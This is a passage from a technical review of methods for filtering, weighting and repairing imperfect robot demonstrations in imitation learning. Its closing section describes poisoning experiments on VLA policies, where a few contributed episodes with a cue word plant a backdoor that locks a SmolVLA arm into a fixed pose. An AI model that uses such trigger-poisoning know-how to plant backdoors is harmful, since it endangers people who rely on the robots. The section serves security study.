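X is the Fourier transform of the position x, and T is the number of time steps. The sum does not depend on how the power is spread over frequencies, which is what distinguishes a tremor from a reach. If the gripper works half a metre from the origin, a 1 mm tremor raises W by about two parts in a million, while one extra frame in a 300-frame recording raises it by 0.7%. The published formulas do not correct for length, so unless the software does, W mostly measures duration.

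Duration can still be a useful signal, because clumsy operators are often slow. In eight simulated tests, removing the half of the recordings with the highest W raised average success from 58% to 74%, compared with 72% when removing the half with the worst human quality labels. The researchers also filtered the recordings from the five older adults that they had used to fine-tune π0.5. Removing 40% of each person's recordings raised average success at opening a microwave from 15% to 38%, and all five robots improved. Neither they nor Kulkarni and colleagues compared their filters with keeping the shortest recordings.

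Filtering the invented collection by either SAL or W would remove the detour and the rescue, the two longest recordings, and keep the jerky one. Filtering by TED would probably remove the rescue and the jerky recording and keep the detour, because a smooth curve can follow it closely. All three filters would keep the dangerous recording.

Smoothness scores also need a separate check that the task was completed, as *No Free Checker* points out. Bassi tested TED without such a check on 3,900 machine-generated attempts of equal length, 18% of which succeeded. A policy trained on the half with the best TED scores succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for a random half and 89% for the successful attempts alone. Failed attempts often hovered in one place, and a smooth curve fits hovering very well. RINSE assumes that failures have already been removed, and Bassi had to rebuild TED from its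 published description. The result is therefore a warning against using TED on unchecked data, but it does not show that TED fails on successful recordings.

### Predictable actions and steady progress

An operator whose actions depend consistently on what the robot observes is easier to copy. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, built a filter called DemInf on this idea. It looks for recordings that raise the mutual information between states S and actions A:

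I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the entropy of the actions, and H(A | S) is the entropy that remains once the state is known. Suppose the block is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If operators always reach towards it, I is one bit. If they reach the wrong way 10% of the time, I falls to 0.53 bits. If they always reach left, wherever the block is, the actions are perfectly predictable but I is zero, because the actions don't depend on the state.

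DemInf first trains networks that compress images and actions into short lists of numbers. For each recorded moment, it finds the most similar moments in the collection. A moment gets a low score if many others have similar images but different actions. DemInf then averages the scores over each recording and removes the recordings with the lowest averages.

On simulated tasks with images, DemInf improved success by over 10% on the can task and was the only filter tested that improved success on the nut-and-peg task. On two real tasks, it did better than removing a random half of the data. On one of these, putting a pen in a cup, using all the data worked slightly better than DemInf, even though half of the data contained deliberate mistakes. The team suggests that the network needed the extra data to learn to interpret the images in this harder task.

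DemInf would probably remove the jerky recordings and the rescues, since tremors and recoveries differ each time. It could keep the detours if all the operators made the same one. Hejna and colleagues warn that DemInf can favour long pauses, because a motionless robot is easy to predict.

A filter that measures progress avoids that problem. In *SCIZOR*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate how much time separates two images from a recording. If two images are two seconds apart but the network estimates half a second, the task has fallen 1.5 seconds behind schedule. SCIZOR deletes the time steps that fall too far behind. It also deletes stretches with almost the same images and actions as another stretch.

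The team tested SCIZOR on three collections:

| Collection | Data deleted | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic (simulated tasks) | 29.6% | 56.9% | 62.3% |
| Open X-Embodiment (tested in simulation) | 15.8% | 20.0% | 28.1% |
| Sirius-Fleet (real robot) | 7.9% | 46.7% | 79.6% |

SCIZOR also beat random deletion of the same amount of data by 16.1 percentage points on average. The gain on Sirius-Fleet is the most convincing, because the team chose SCIZOR's deletion thresholds by comparing results on the other two collections. Sirius-Fleet consists of robot attempts with human interventions, so good and bad stretches often occur in the same recording.

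In the invented collection, SCIZOR would shorten the detour and cut the slip out of the rescue. It would keep the dangerous recording unchanged because no other recording makes faster progress. The method assumes that tasks advance steadily, so it could also delete necessary waiting or repetition, such as stirring a pot.

### Testing the recordings on a robot

Some demonstrations look fine but teach a strategy that the robot cannot carry out reliably. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, find these by letting a robot try. Their method, Demo-SCORE, works as follows:

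1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving several versions along the way.
2. Run each version on the task and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train small classifiers to predict from the robot's state whether an attempt will succeed, and keep the one that works best on attempts by the final version.
4. Apply that classifier to every moment of each demonstration, and average the results.
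5. Remove demonstrations with a below-threshold average and train a new policy on the rest.

Demo-SCORE raised success rates by an average of 15 to 35 percentage points in simulation and almost 30 points across four real-world tasks. On a simulated nut-and-peg task, success rose from 79.9% to 94.4% with 400 attempts, and to 92.0% with fewer than 100. The filter also found faults that people could easily miss. In a task where the robot had to pick up a strawberry, the filter removed many demonstrations that approached from above, a strategy that often failed when the robot copied it.

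Demo-SCORE shows only that some demonstrations resemble failed attempts, not that they caused the failures. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, try to estimate the effect of each demonstration directly. They train a policy, run it 25 to 100 times, and score each demonstration ξ by

Ψ(ξ) = average over attempts of R × Σ Σ I(attempted action, demonstrated action)

R is +1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failure. The term I is how much more likely the attempted action would become if the demonstrated action counted for more in training. The sums run over all the actions in the attempt and in the demonstration. CUPID estimates I from the network's gradients, without retraining the policy for each demonstration. If a demonstration contributed equally to the actions in four successes and twelve failures, its total is 4 − 12 = −8, and CUPID is likely to remove it.

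Filtering demonstrations can expose a shortcut that a robot has learned from them. In one test of CUPID, a filtering method, a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Horizontal pulls were more common in demonstrations with a white background, so the robot often pulled horizontally whenever the background was white, even when another book lay on top, and the upper book fell. CUPID removed demonstrations that taught this association, and the success rate rose from 44% to 84%.

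CUPID did less well in the eight simulated tests of *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, where using it to remove half the demonstrations lowered average success from 58% to 53%. Part of the reason may be that the same share was removed in every test. Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on the nut-and-peg task, whereas about 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube.

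Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace the robot's attempts with a few trusted demonstrations. Their method, QoQ, scores each recorded step by its best match among the trusted steps:

score(s, a) = max over trusted (s′, a′) of g(s′, a′) · g(s, a)

Here g is the direction in which training on a step would change the network, scaled to length one. A score near 1 means that training on the step helps the network imitate some trusted step. The score uses the maximum over trusted steps because a trusted example of turning a screw gives little information about the quality of a grasp. QoQ averages the scores over each recording and keeps the recordings with the highest averages. Its policies beat policies from filters based on image or action similarity by up to 23 percentage points in simulation and up to 30 on real robots.

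Demo-SCORE and CUPID would keep the dangerous recording unless the people judging the attempts counted a near miss as a failure. With QoQ, users could choose trusted demonstrations that stay well away from people. The other filters offer no similar way to set a safety requirement, though users could add a distance check if the recordings include people's positions.

### Costs and claims

The filters that are best able to take account of what the user wants also require the most work:

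| Filter | What people supply | Robot attempts | Work before final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINSE | Successful demonstrations | None | Under a second per recording |
| Power spectrum | Nothing extra | None | About 10 seconds for 300 recordings |
| DemInf | Successful demonstrations | None | Training two networks (about 300 minutes) |
| SCIZOR | Mostly good demonstrations | None | Training a progress network and comparing video clips |
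| Demo-SCORE | Successful demonstrations and a verdict on each attempt | Under 100 to 400 | Training a policy and several classifiers |
| CUPID | Successful demonstrations and a verdict on each attempt | 25 to 100 | Training a policy and estimating influence (about 360 minutes) |
| QoQ | About ten trusted demonstrations | None | Training a policy and computing gradients |

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* reports the times in minutes, which depend on the hardware. If an attempt and the reset after it take two minutes, 100 attempts take more than three hours. Developers would spend some of that time anyway, because they have to test their policies. But the first policy has learned from the unfiltered data, so testing it near people could be dangerous.

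Researchers measured several of the gains on collections they had made worse on purpose. Half of Hejna and colleagues' demonstrations on the pen task were deliberately poor, and Chen and colleagues used scripts to produce the unreliable strategies in their simulations. Lee and colleagues' simulated collection mixed 100 successes with 100 failures, and they set QoQ to keep 100 recordings, the same as the number of successes. Labeling each recording as a success or a failure would have been enough to separate them. Success labels would also have been the best filter for Bassi's machine-generated attempts.

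Artificial faults allow a useful check because the researcher knows which recordings are bad. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that filters which look only at actions can detect small disturbances but miss structural errors. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) damaged 64 of 80 simulated demonstrations by opening the gripper too early. The filter that was best at ranking damaged recordings below clean ones led to a policy with 13% success, while a less accurate filter led to one with 90%. Each filter kept 60 recordings, at least 44 of them damaged, so it is unclear why removing at most 20 bad recordings would raise success from 3% to 90%. The result needs repeating on other tasks before anyone relies on it.

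A filter should also beat random deletion of the same number of recordings, since training on fewer recordings can change a robot's performance for reasons unrelated to their quality. SCIZOR and CUPID passed this test, as did DemInf and RINSE on real robots. Chen and colleagues compared Demo-SCORE with several other ways of using the robot's attempts, but their main results do not include random deletion. The power-spectrum study compared its filter with random deletion, but only on the quality labels of the remaining recordings, not on the success of the trained policies.

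The gain from filtering can also depend on the policy. Bassi removed the jerkiest half of the machine-generated attempts. With a simple cloning network, this made no clear difference (33% success, compared with 36% for a random half), but with a diffusion policy it nearly doubled success, from 12% to 21%. By contrast, Agia and colleagues selected data using small diffusion policies and found that the selected data also improved π0 after fine-tuning. If that holds more widely, developers could filter data with a small policy before training a large one.

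There is little evidence from large collections. SCIZOR's gain on Open X-Embodiment was measured on two simulated tasks and two training runs. Lee and colleagues also applied QoQ to DROID, but Hejna and colleagues leave large collections to future work, partly because their filter might keep only the easiest tasks. CUPID's calculations take about as much computation as training the policy. Chen and colleagues recommend Demo-SCORE only for the last stage of training, since earlier stages may benefit from more varied data.

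### Rare strategies and recoveries

Filtering can remove the recordings that a robot needs when something unusual happens. If ten of 300 recordings show a recovery from a slip, a filter that gives recoveries low scores can delete all ten. Deleting a random half of the 300 would leave about five of the recoveries, with a less than 0.1% chance of losing all ten.

Agia and colleagues produced a case like this on a real robot. The robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf, and two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin while the rest picked it up. The team then changed the weight distribution inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and always failed. DemInf's selection did not help, because the pick-up demonstrations varied more and therefore scored lower. CUPID raised success to between 84% and 88%, but it had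 information about the change that DemInf lacked, because the robot had already attempted the task with the altered bin.

Kulkarni and colleagues describe the balance between quality and quantity with a formula for the expected error after keeping k recordings:

E(k) ≈ σ²(k) + C·d / (kT)

σ² is the inconsistency of the actions in the recordings that remain, d is the complexity of the policy, T is the length of a recording and C is a constant. Suppose that C·d/T is 30 and that filtering 300 recordings down to 50 lowers σ² from 1.0 to 0.6. The error then rises from 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the filter has gone too far. Keeping 100 recordings with σ² at 0.7 would give 1.0, better than either. The formula counts recordings but not the situations they cover, so it would miss the loss of all ten recoveries. Kulkarni and colleagues note that filtering helps only if the remaining recordings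 still cover what the task requires.

One answer is to remove only the bad parts of a recording. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, first sort whole demonstrations into good and bad. They then model the features z of the good segments and measure how unusual every other segment is:

D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

μ is the average of the good segments and Σ describes how they normally vary. A grasp that is 3 cm off counts as three units if good grasps typically vary by 1 cm, but only one unit if they vary by 3 cm. The program discards segments that are too far from normal and keeps the rest, which improved policies in simulation and on a real arm. An earlier method called S2I also divides demonstrations into segments and trains a network to separate good from bad.

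In the rescue recording, GiB should remove the slip and could keep the second grasp. But if the block has rolled to the edge of the table, the second grasp is also unusual, so GiB might discard it too.

Hejna and colleagues did not filter single steps, because grasping is naturally harder to predict than free movement and their filter would have deleted the grasps. When Lee and colleagues selected single steps, they instead got too many grasps and too few of the movements leading up to them. Both teams therefore score whole recordings.

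As a compromise, SCIZOR bases half of each step's score on the average for the whole recording. It beat DemInf by 19.2 percentage points on Sirius-Fleet but did not beat it on RoboMimic, where quality differs mainly between operators. Its formula carries part of a bad score forward in time, so it may delete the start of a recovery along with the slip. If the policy learns action chunks of 16 steps, the chunks for the 15 steps before a deleted slip still contain part of the slip, unless the program removes that too.

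Finer filtering does not always help. Demo-SCORE did about as well when it removed chunks of demonstrations (93.4% success) as when it removed whole demonstrations (94.4%). *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) scored each phase of a task separately and combined the rankings. This usually gave worse results than a single well-chosen score, because combining the rankings diluted the signal from the phase that contained the error.

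Another approach is to keep every recording but give the poor ones less weight. If half the recordings show a bad action at some point in the task, and each of those counts a tenth as much as a good one, the bad action's share of the blend falls from 50% to 9%. After a slip, however, the rescues may be the only recordings that show what to do. They would then make up the whole blend at that point, even at a tenth of the normal weight, so a policy that learns the blend accurately would still recover.

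Kulkarni and colleagues tried RINSE's scores as weights in Re-Mix, so that smooth recordings counted up to about ten times as much as rough ones. The resulting shares for seven robot datasets closely matched those Re-Mix found without the scores. The team did not report how well policies trained with the new shares performed, so it is unclear whether smoothness weights protect recoveries in practice.

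## Comparisons of training methods that tolerate bad demonstrations

Most methods that tolerate bad demonstrations keep all the recordings and use weighted behaviour cloning, which looks for the network settings θ that maximise

Σᵢ wᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of recorded moment i. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary cloning with logarithmic loss. If every weight is either 0 or 1, it is filtering.

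*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) shows that weighting all the data equally favours common behaviours. A rare behaviour might be a mistake that should count for less or a rescue that should count for more, and we can't tell which from its frequency. The methods differ mainly in where they get better weights.

### Confidence scores and trusted examples

The most direct way to find out which demonstrations are good is to have a person rate the recordings. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) uses a confidence score r, the probability that a recorded moment came from an optimal demonstrator. If a share α of all recorded moments came from an optimal demonstrator, Bayes' rule gives each moment the weight r/α. With α at one third, a moment with 90% confidence has a weight of 2.7 and one with 10% confidence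 has a weight of 0.3.

Wu and colleagues' two methods need people to score only part of the data. The first, 2IWIL, trains a classifier on the scored moments, uses it to predict scores for the rest, and weights all the data by these scores. The second, IC-GAIL, works without predicting scores. It blends the robot's own behaviour with the bad part of the scored data, in the proportions α and 1 − α, where α is the good share of the whole collection. It trains the robot until the blend matches the collection, at which point the robot's behaviour must match the good part.

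Both methods build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a second network learns to tell the robot's attempts from the recordings, and the robot earns a reward when the network can't tell them apart. The robot therefore has to practise during training, which plain cloning doesn't require.

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walking and running figures. A third of the demonstrations came from a fully trained program and the rest from two half-trained ones. Another program, standing in for a human rater, scored 20% of the moments in the data. IC-GAIL came close to the best program's performance on four tasks, and both methods clearly beat GAIL trained without the scores. On one figure, they also tolerated random errors in the scores. Human raters make systematic errors too, though. If they all approve of drivers rolling through stop signs, those demonstrations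 get high weights.

A small set of trusted recordings can replace the scores. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, introduced a method called DWBC for collections in which most demonstrations may be bad. It trains a classifier D on trusted recordings T and an unlabelled mixture U, with the loss

η E_T[−log D] + E_U[−log(1 − D)] − η E_T[−log(1 − D)]

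The first term trains the classifier to give trusted moments high values, and the second trains it to give the mixture low ones. The mixture also contains some good moments, so the third term subtracts their contribution to the second, where η is their share of the mixture. If 20% of the mixture is good and a movement is three times as common in the trusted set as in the mixture, a perfect classifier gives the movement 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is the confidence score a perfect rater would give. If the developers wrongly set η at 10%, the classifier gives it 0.3.

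DWBC uses the classifier's output to set the cloning weights, but also feeds the policy's own predictions into the classifier. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) notes that this may stop the classifier from estimating the right ratio. The paper compares DWBC with DemoDICE, which Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022) designed to match the trusted behaviour while penalising departures from the collection as a whole. One test used noisy expert recordings, and another used everything a program had recorded while learning. DWBC and DemoDICE each did well on only one test, while simpler weighting with a separately trained classifier did well on both.

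The trusted set is also usually small. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) notes that such classifiers overfit easily. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) finds that they become biased when the untrusted data greatly outnumber the trusted, and adds a term to the classifier's training to counter the bias.

A larger problem for robots is that good behaviour may not resemble the trusted examples. If none of ten trusted recordings includes a slip, the classifier can give recoveries from slips in the mixed data a weight near zero, and the robot would learn almost nothing about recovering. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) criticises weighting by resemblance for this reason. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) instead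 weights a recorded action by whether it improves on what the current policy would do, so a useful action can count even if no expert was ever in that situation. Developers can also supply examples they know are bad. SafeDICE uses examples of unsafe behaviour, and *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adapts DWBC by subtracting the output of a second classifier trained on bad data.

### Agreement with an earlier version of the policy

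*Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) trains a policy without scores or trusted examples. The method first clones all the data, then clones it again with each action weighted by the probability that the first policy gave it. The second policy supplies the weights for the third round, and so on.

The effect is easiest to see at a single point in the task where demonstrators either act well or all make the same mistake. If 60% act well, ordinary cloning gives the good action a probability of 60%. In the next round its weighted share is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, against 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the mistake, so its probability rises to 0.36/0.52, or 69%. A policy that learns each round perfectly would continue like this:

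| Demonstrators who act well | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 88% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 23% | 12% |

Each round multiplies the odds of the good action by the same factor, 1.5 in the first row and 0.67 in the second. The method therefore reduces errors that appear in a minority of demonstrations but amplifies those that appear in a majority. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) describes the same drift towards bad data in confidence-based methods when most demonstrations are bad.

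The good action doesn't need a majority if the mistakes differ. If 40% act well and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten wrong actions, each wrong action starts at only 6%, so the good action rises to 82% and 97%. As noted earlier, scattered errors do less harm than shared ones.

It also explains a striking result in Sasaki and Yamashina's main comparison, again on simulated figures. They combined demonstrations with error rates from 5% to 100%, so on average more than half the actions were random, and their method still matched the expert program. In the table, 1.0 is the expert's score and 0 that of random movement:

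| Method | Extra information | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with earlier policy | None | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 2IWIL | Confidence scores and practice | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.22 |
| IC-GAIL | Confidence scores and practice | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1.23 |
| T-REX | Rankings and practice | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

The competing methods' scores depend on how well Sasaki and Yamashina prepared the extra information. For example, they gave full confidence only to error-free demonstrations, although the lowest error rate they list is 5%.

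Part of the method's success comes from averaging the policies of five networks. In a separate test on four figures, a single cloned network scored 0.20 on average, five cloned networks scored 0.44, and five networks with the agreement weights scored 0.75. Training five networks for five rounds takes 25 times as much computation as ordinary cloning.

The method did worse when the mistake was always the same action, which was doing nothing. This is a concern when operators pause during demonstrations. With continuous actions, the most common action is the one around which the recordings are most densely packed, and pauses are packed very tightly. Suppose 30% of the recorded movements at some point are shorter than 0.1 mm, while the other 70% are spread evenly over 10 mm. The pauses are then about 43 times as dense, so repeated weighting could teach the robot to stand still even though most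 operators were moving.

Legitimate minority strategies are also at risk. In the recycling-bin test, one third of the demonstrations used the strategy that the robot later needed, but after five perfect rounds the robot would choose it only 3% of the time.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

An operator's earlier mistakes are a reason to trust their next unusual action less. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, built a method called ILEED on this idea. It needs to know who made each recording but not how good they are. When there is a fixed list of possible actions, the model of demonstrator i is

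πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

Here π* is the intended policy, |A| is the number of possible actions, and ρᵢ(s) is demonstrator i's skill in situation s. A demonstrator with a skill of 1 always follows the intended policy, and one with a skill of 0 acts at random. The program estimates the skills and the intended policy together by finding the values that make the recordings most probable.

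This amounts to weighting each action by the probability that it was intentional. Suppose there are ten actions and the current estimate of the intended policy gives one of them a probability of 1%. If a demonstrator with a skill of 0.5 takes that action, its weight is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.05), or 9%. The weight rises to 66% if the demonstrator's skill is 0.95. An unusual action by a skilled demonstrator therefore still counts, which is not possible with the agreement method.

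In a simple simulated game with moving obstacles, ILEED scored 0.91 when only one of ten demonstrators was competent, while ordinary behavioral cloning scored 0.18. The other nine demonstrators acted almost entirely at random, which exactly matches the assumption in ILEED's model.

Beliaev and colleagues also tested ILEED on recordings by six human operators doing the robomimic nut-and-peg task. Averaged over seven combinations of operators, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for cloning with memory. Both methods reached 78.0% with all six operators together, where differences in skill should be most informative. In *Towards Effective Utilization of Mixed-Quality Demonstrations in Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Chen, Fang and colleagues later tested ILEED on smaller samples from three robomimic tasks and found an average relative gain of only 0.97%.

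People's mistakes probably fit ILEED's model badly. If five of six operators lift the arm too high in the same way, the most probable explanation under the model is that the high path is correct and the sixth operator is unskilled. ILEED would then discount the only good demonstrations.

### Repairing the recorded actions

If the robot's situation is informative but the operator's response was poor, a program can keep the situation and replace the response. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, do this in four steps:

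1. Flag the most unusual half of the recorded states (here, the robot's sensor readings) and, separately, the most unusual half of the actions.
2. Train diffusion models on the pairs in which neither half is flagged.
3. If only the action in a pair is flagged, generate a new one that suits the state. If only the state is flagged, generate a state that suits the action. Leave the pair alone if the estimated noise is small.
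4. Discard pairs in which both are flagged, and train any policy on the rest.

In a simulated task where an arm lifts an object to a target, the researchers added random noise to 20% of the states and 20% of the actions. Ordinary cloning then succeeded 44% of the time, while cloning on the repaired data succeeded 91% of the time. The gain was smaller for pushing an object (from 68% to 80%) and for turning a block in a robot hand (from 46% to 52%).

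The result depends heavily on how much of the data the program treats as clean. Success on the lifting task was 91% when it treated half of the states and actions as clean, but 33% at 40% and 3% at 30%, possibly because the diffusion models had far fewer clean pairs to learn from. When the program treated 90% as clean, success was 54% because too much noise got through.

This kind of noise resembles the errors of a faulty sensor more than those of a clumsy person. An operator's detour consists of many steps that each look normal, so the program may not flag any of them. Even if it does, it replaces the flagged action with one that is typical for that state, which may itself be a mistake if most operators make it.

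Chen, Fang and colleagues developed S2I, the segment-sorting method mentioned earlier, to handle human mistakes. It starts a new segment wherever the gripper opens or closes or the arm stops, and uses three expert demonstrations to identify the poor segments. For each poor segment, it finds a more direct path through the recorded positions, leaving out points that lead too far from the segment's end. It keeps the images from the detour but changes the actions paired with them to lead back to the direct path, so the robot learns how to correct a detour.

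On the samples from robomimic, S2I raised the success of cloning with memory by 21% in relative terms. Removing all the recordings by the worse operators lowered success by 12%, even though the labels were correct. The samples contained only ten to 50 demonstrations, so the robot needed nearly all of them, which may be why filtering did better in the larger collections described earlier. Repair also has to be selective, because success fell by 27% when the program straightened every segment, including the good ones.

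In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) consider both the recorded actions and nearby actions that the person didn't show but may have meant. Their method suits demonstrations with small slips, such as overshooting a target.

Distributionally robust methods instead prepare a robot for the worst case among all conditions close to those in its data. In 2025, Gahlawat and colleagues proposed an architecture that trains the policy to avoid the errors that the robot's physics would amplify most. A second controller keeps the real motion within a guaranteed distance of the planned one despite disturbances. But the plan comes from the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator swings the arm past someone's face, the controller keeps the robot close to that path.

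### How a robot can outperform its demonstrators

A robot can do better than every demonstrator by combining their strengths. Beliaev and colleagues put three simulated tasks in a row and tested ILEED, which models each demonstrator's skill, with three demonstrators who were each an expert in one task and almost random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When all three were experts at everything, ILEED scored slightly less than they did (0.89 against 0.94), so modelling skill slightly lowers performance when there are no mistakes to correct.

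Combining strengths still requires someone to have shown each part well. Ranking methods can go further. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts with recordings that people have ranked from worst to best. It learns a reward for each moment such that the better recordings have higher totals. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for two recordings, the predicted probability that B is better is

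e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The program adjusts the reward until it predicts the given ranking, then trains a policy by reinforcement learning to maximise that reward. Suppose three recordings of moving a block take 30, 20 and 15 seconds, and people rank faster ones higher. A reward of −1 per second gives totals of −30, −20 and −15, which fits the ranking. A robot that maximises this reward may find a ten-second route that nobody demonstrated.

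Other rewards, including dangerous ones, can fit the ranking equally well. If the arm passed 40 cm from a colleague in the slowest recording, 30 cm in the next and 20 cm in the fastest, a reward for getting closer to the colleague would also predict the ranking. Optimising that reward would steer the arm into the colleague. The ranking also constrains the robot less the further it goes beyond its demonstrations. Even the reward for speed sets no safe limit, because the ranking contains no dangerously fast recording in last place.

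D-REX, described in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), produces the rankings automatically. It trains a clone to imitate the demonstrations, has the clone attempt the task with more and more random actions, and assumes that attempts with more randomness are worse. If the clone errs in 20% of 50 steps and a random action is wrong 90% of the time, the expected number of errors is 10 without added randomness, 27.5 when half the actions are random, and 45 when all are. The ranking is correct on average as long as the clone performs better than chance.

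However, random actions also disrupt bad habits. If all the operators lift the arm too high, the clone does so most consistently in the attempts without added randomness. D-REX ranks those attempts highest, so the learned reward may favour lifting the arm too high. Letting a real arm move at random near people or fragile objects would also be risky.

Other methods add a reward for exploring. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined imitation with curiosity, a reward for reaching situations unlike the demonstrations. Their programs beat the demonstrators in Atari games and simulated locomotion. The researchers warn that curiosity-driven methods can optimise something the demonstrations never implied.

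### Few tests on real robot arms

Most of the early results come from simulations in which the demonstrations contained artificial errors. The robomimic experiments showed that such errors are a poor guide to human ones. Wu and colleagues, Sasaki and Yamashina, Beliaev and colleagues, and Chen, Yong and Sun tested their methods only in simulation, though Beliaev and colleagues used human demonstrations.

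The agreement method did disappointingly in a further test on simulated arms. In Chen, Yong and Sun's comparison, it succeeded 53% of the time at lifting an object and 71% at pushing, compared with 51% and 72% for five cloned networks without the weights. Chen, Yong and Sun had developed a competing method, and they added noise to the states as well, which the agreement method was not designed for. Even so, nearly all of its advantage over a single network seems to have come from averaging.

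S2I has better evidence from real hardware. Chen, Fang and colleagues collected 25 expert and 25 poor demonstrations on a physical arm for each of three tasks, such as pulling out a tissue, and report that S2I improved the trained policies. They ran 20 trials of each policy per task, so only large differences would be reliable.

The older algorithms would be difficult to apply to VLA models. Training a large model 25 times is too expensive for most laboratories. The agreement method and ILEED also need the probability of a recorded action, which diffusion policies and many VLA models do not output directly. Chen, Fang and colleagues left ILEED out of their diffusion-policy tests because it works only with policies that output a particular form of probability distribution.

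The most relevant VLA test is in *π∗0.6*, where labeling data by quality worked better than weighting it. *π0.7* continued to use labels in 2026. Research on weighting has continued separately. For example, *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset*, a 2026 successor to DemoDICE, aims to remove DemoDICE's restrictive assumptions about the data.

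### What each method needs to know in advance

Recordings alone cannot show which of two consistent behaviours people intended, so every method brings in outside information or an assumption:

| Method | What developers must know or assume | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2IWIL, IC-GAIL | How good a sample of the recorded moments is | Raters approve of a bad habit |
| DWBC, DemoDICE | Which recordings are certainly good and, for DWBC, roughly how common good ones are in the rest | Useful behaviour is missing from the trusted set |
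| Agreement with earlier policy | The right action is the most common one at each point | Operators share a mistake or pause often |
| ILEED | Who made each recording, and that mistakes are random | Operators share a mistake |
| Diffusion repair | At least half the states and half the actions are clean | Each step of a detour looks normal |
| S2I | A few expert demonstrations | A necessary detour looks like a poor segment |
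| T-REX | Which recordings are better than others | Something harmful goes along with a high rank |
| D-REX | The cloned policy is better than random movement | The clone has a consistent bad habit |
| Distributionally robust control | An approximate model of the robot's physics | The demonstrator's plan is bad |

ILEED requires the identity of the person who made each recording. A company with its own operators can easily provide this by saving an operator number with each recording, but someone who downloads recordings without those numbers would have to guess.

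## Experiments with deliberately poisoned demonstrations

A planted trigger works much like an accidental shortcut, such as a camera angle that reveals the task. In both cases, the policy learns to link a cue in its input to an action because the two appear together in the recordings. But an attacker can choose a cue that never appears in ordinary tests.

The danger depends on what the attacker knows and can change, which security researchers call the threat model. Someone who uploads a few recordings to an open hub controls only those recordings. A data company can edit a whole dataset, and whoever releases a model also decides how to train it. Researchers carried out all the attacks described here on their own robots or in simulators.

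The experiments also use different definitions of a successful attack. Some count any trial in which the trigger appears and the robot fails its task. Others require one particular action, such as dropping an object. Under the strictest definition, a targeted attack succeeds only if the robot completes a different task that the attacker chose. Robots often fail without any attacker, so a high failure rate means little unless we know how often an unpoisoned robot fails under the same conditions.

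### A few contributed episodes

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested the weakest kind of attacker, a contributor who can add recordings but can't change anything else. They trained SmolVLA on a cheap arm to put a Lego brick on a black square, using 320 clean demonstrations and zero, one or three poisoned ones. In the poisoned recordings, the instruction contained an unusual cue word and the action was always the same pose.

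| Poisoned episodes added | Success with ordinary instructions | Success with the cue word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

The strange word alone cut the unpoisoned robot's success from about 50% to 27.8% (top row), so the baseline for the other rows is 27.8% rather than 50%. One poisoned episode reduced success further to 6.7%, a drop from 25 successes in 90 trials to six in 90 (95% confidence interval for the difference about 10 to 32 percentage points). The interval accounts for chance variation between trials but not between training runs, because the team trained only one model for each number of poisoned episodes.

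The result for three poisoned episodes is more convincing. The arm failed all 90 trials and locked into the pose from the poisoned recordings, which an odd word alone would be unlikely to cause. With one poisoned episode, the arm still moved roughly as usual but rarely finished the task.

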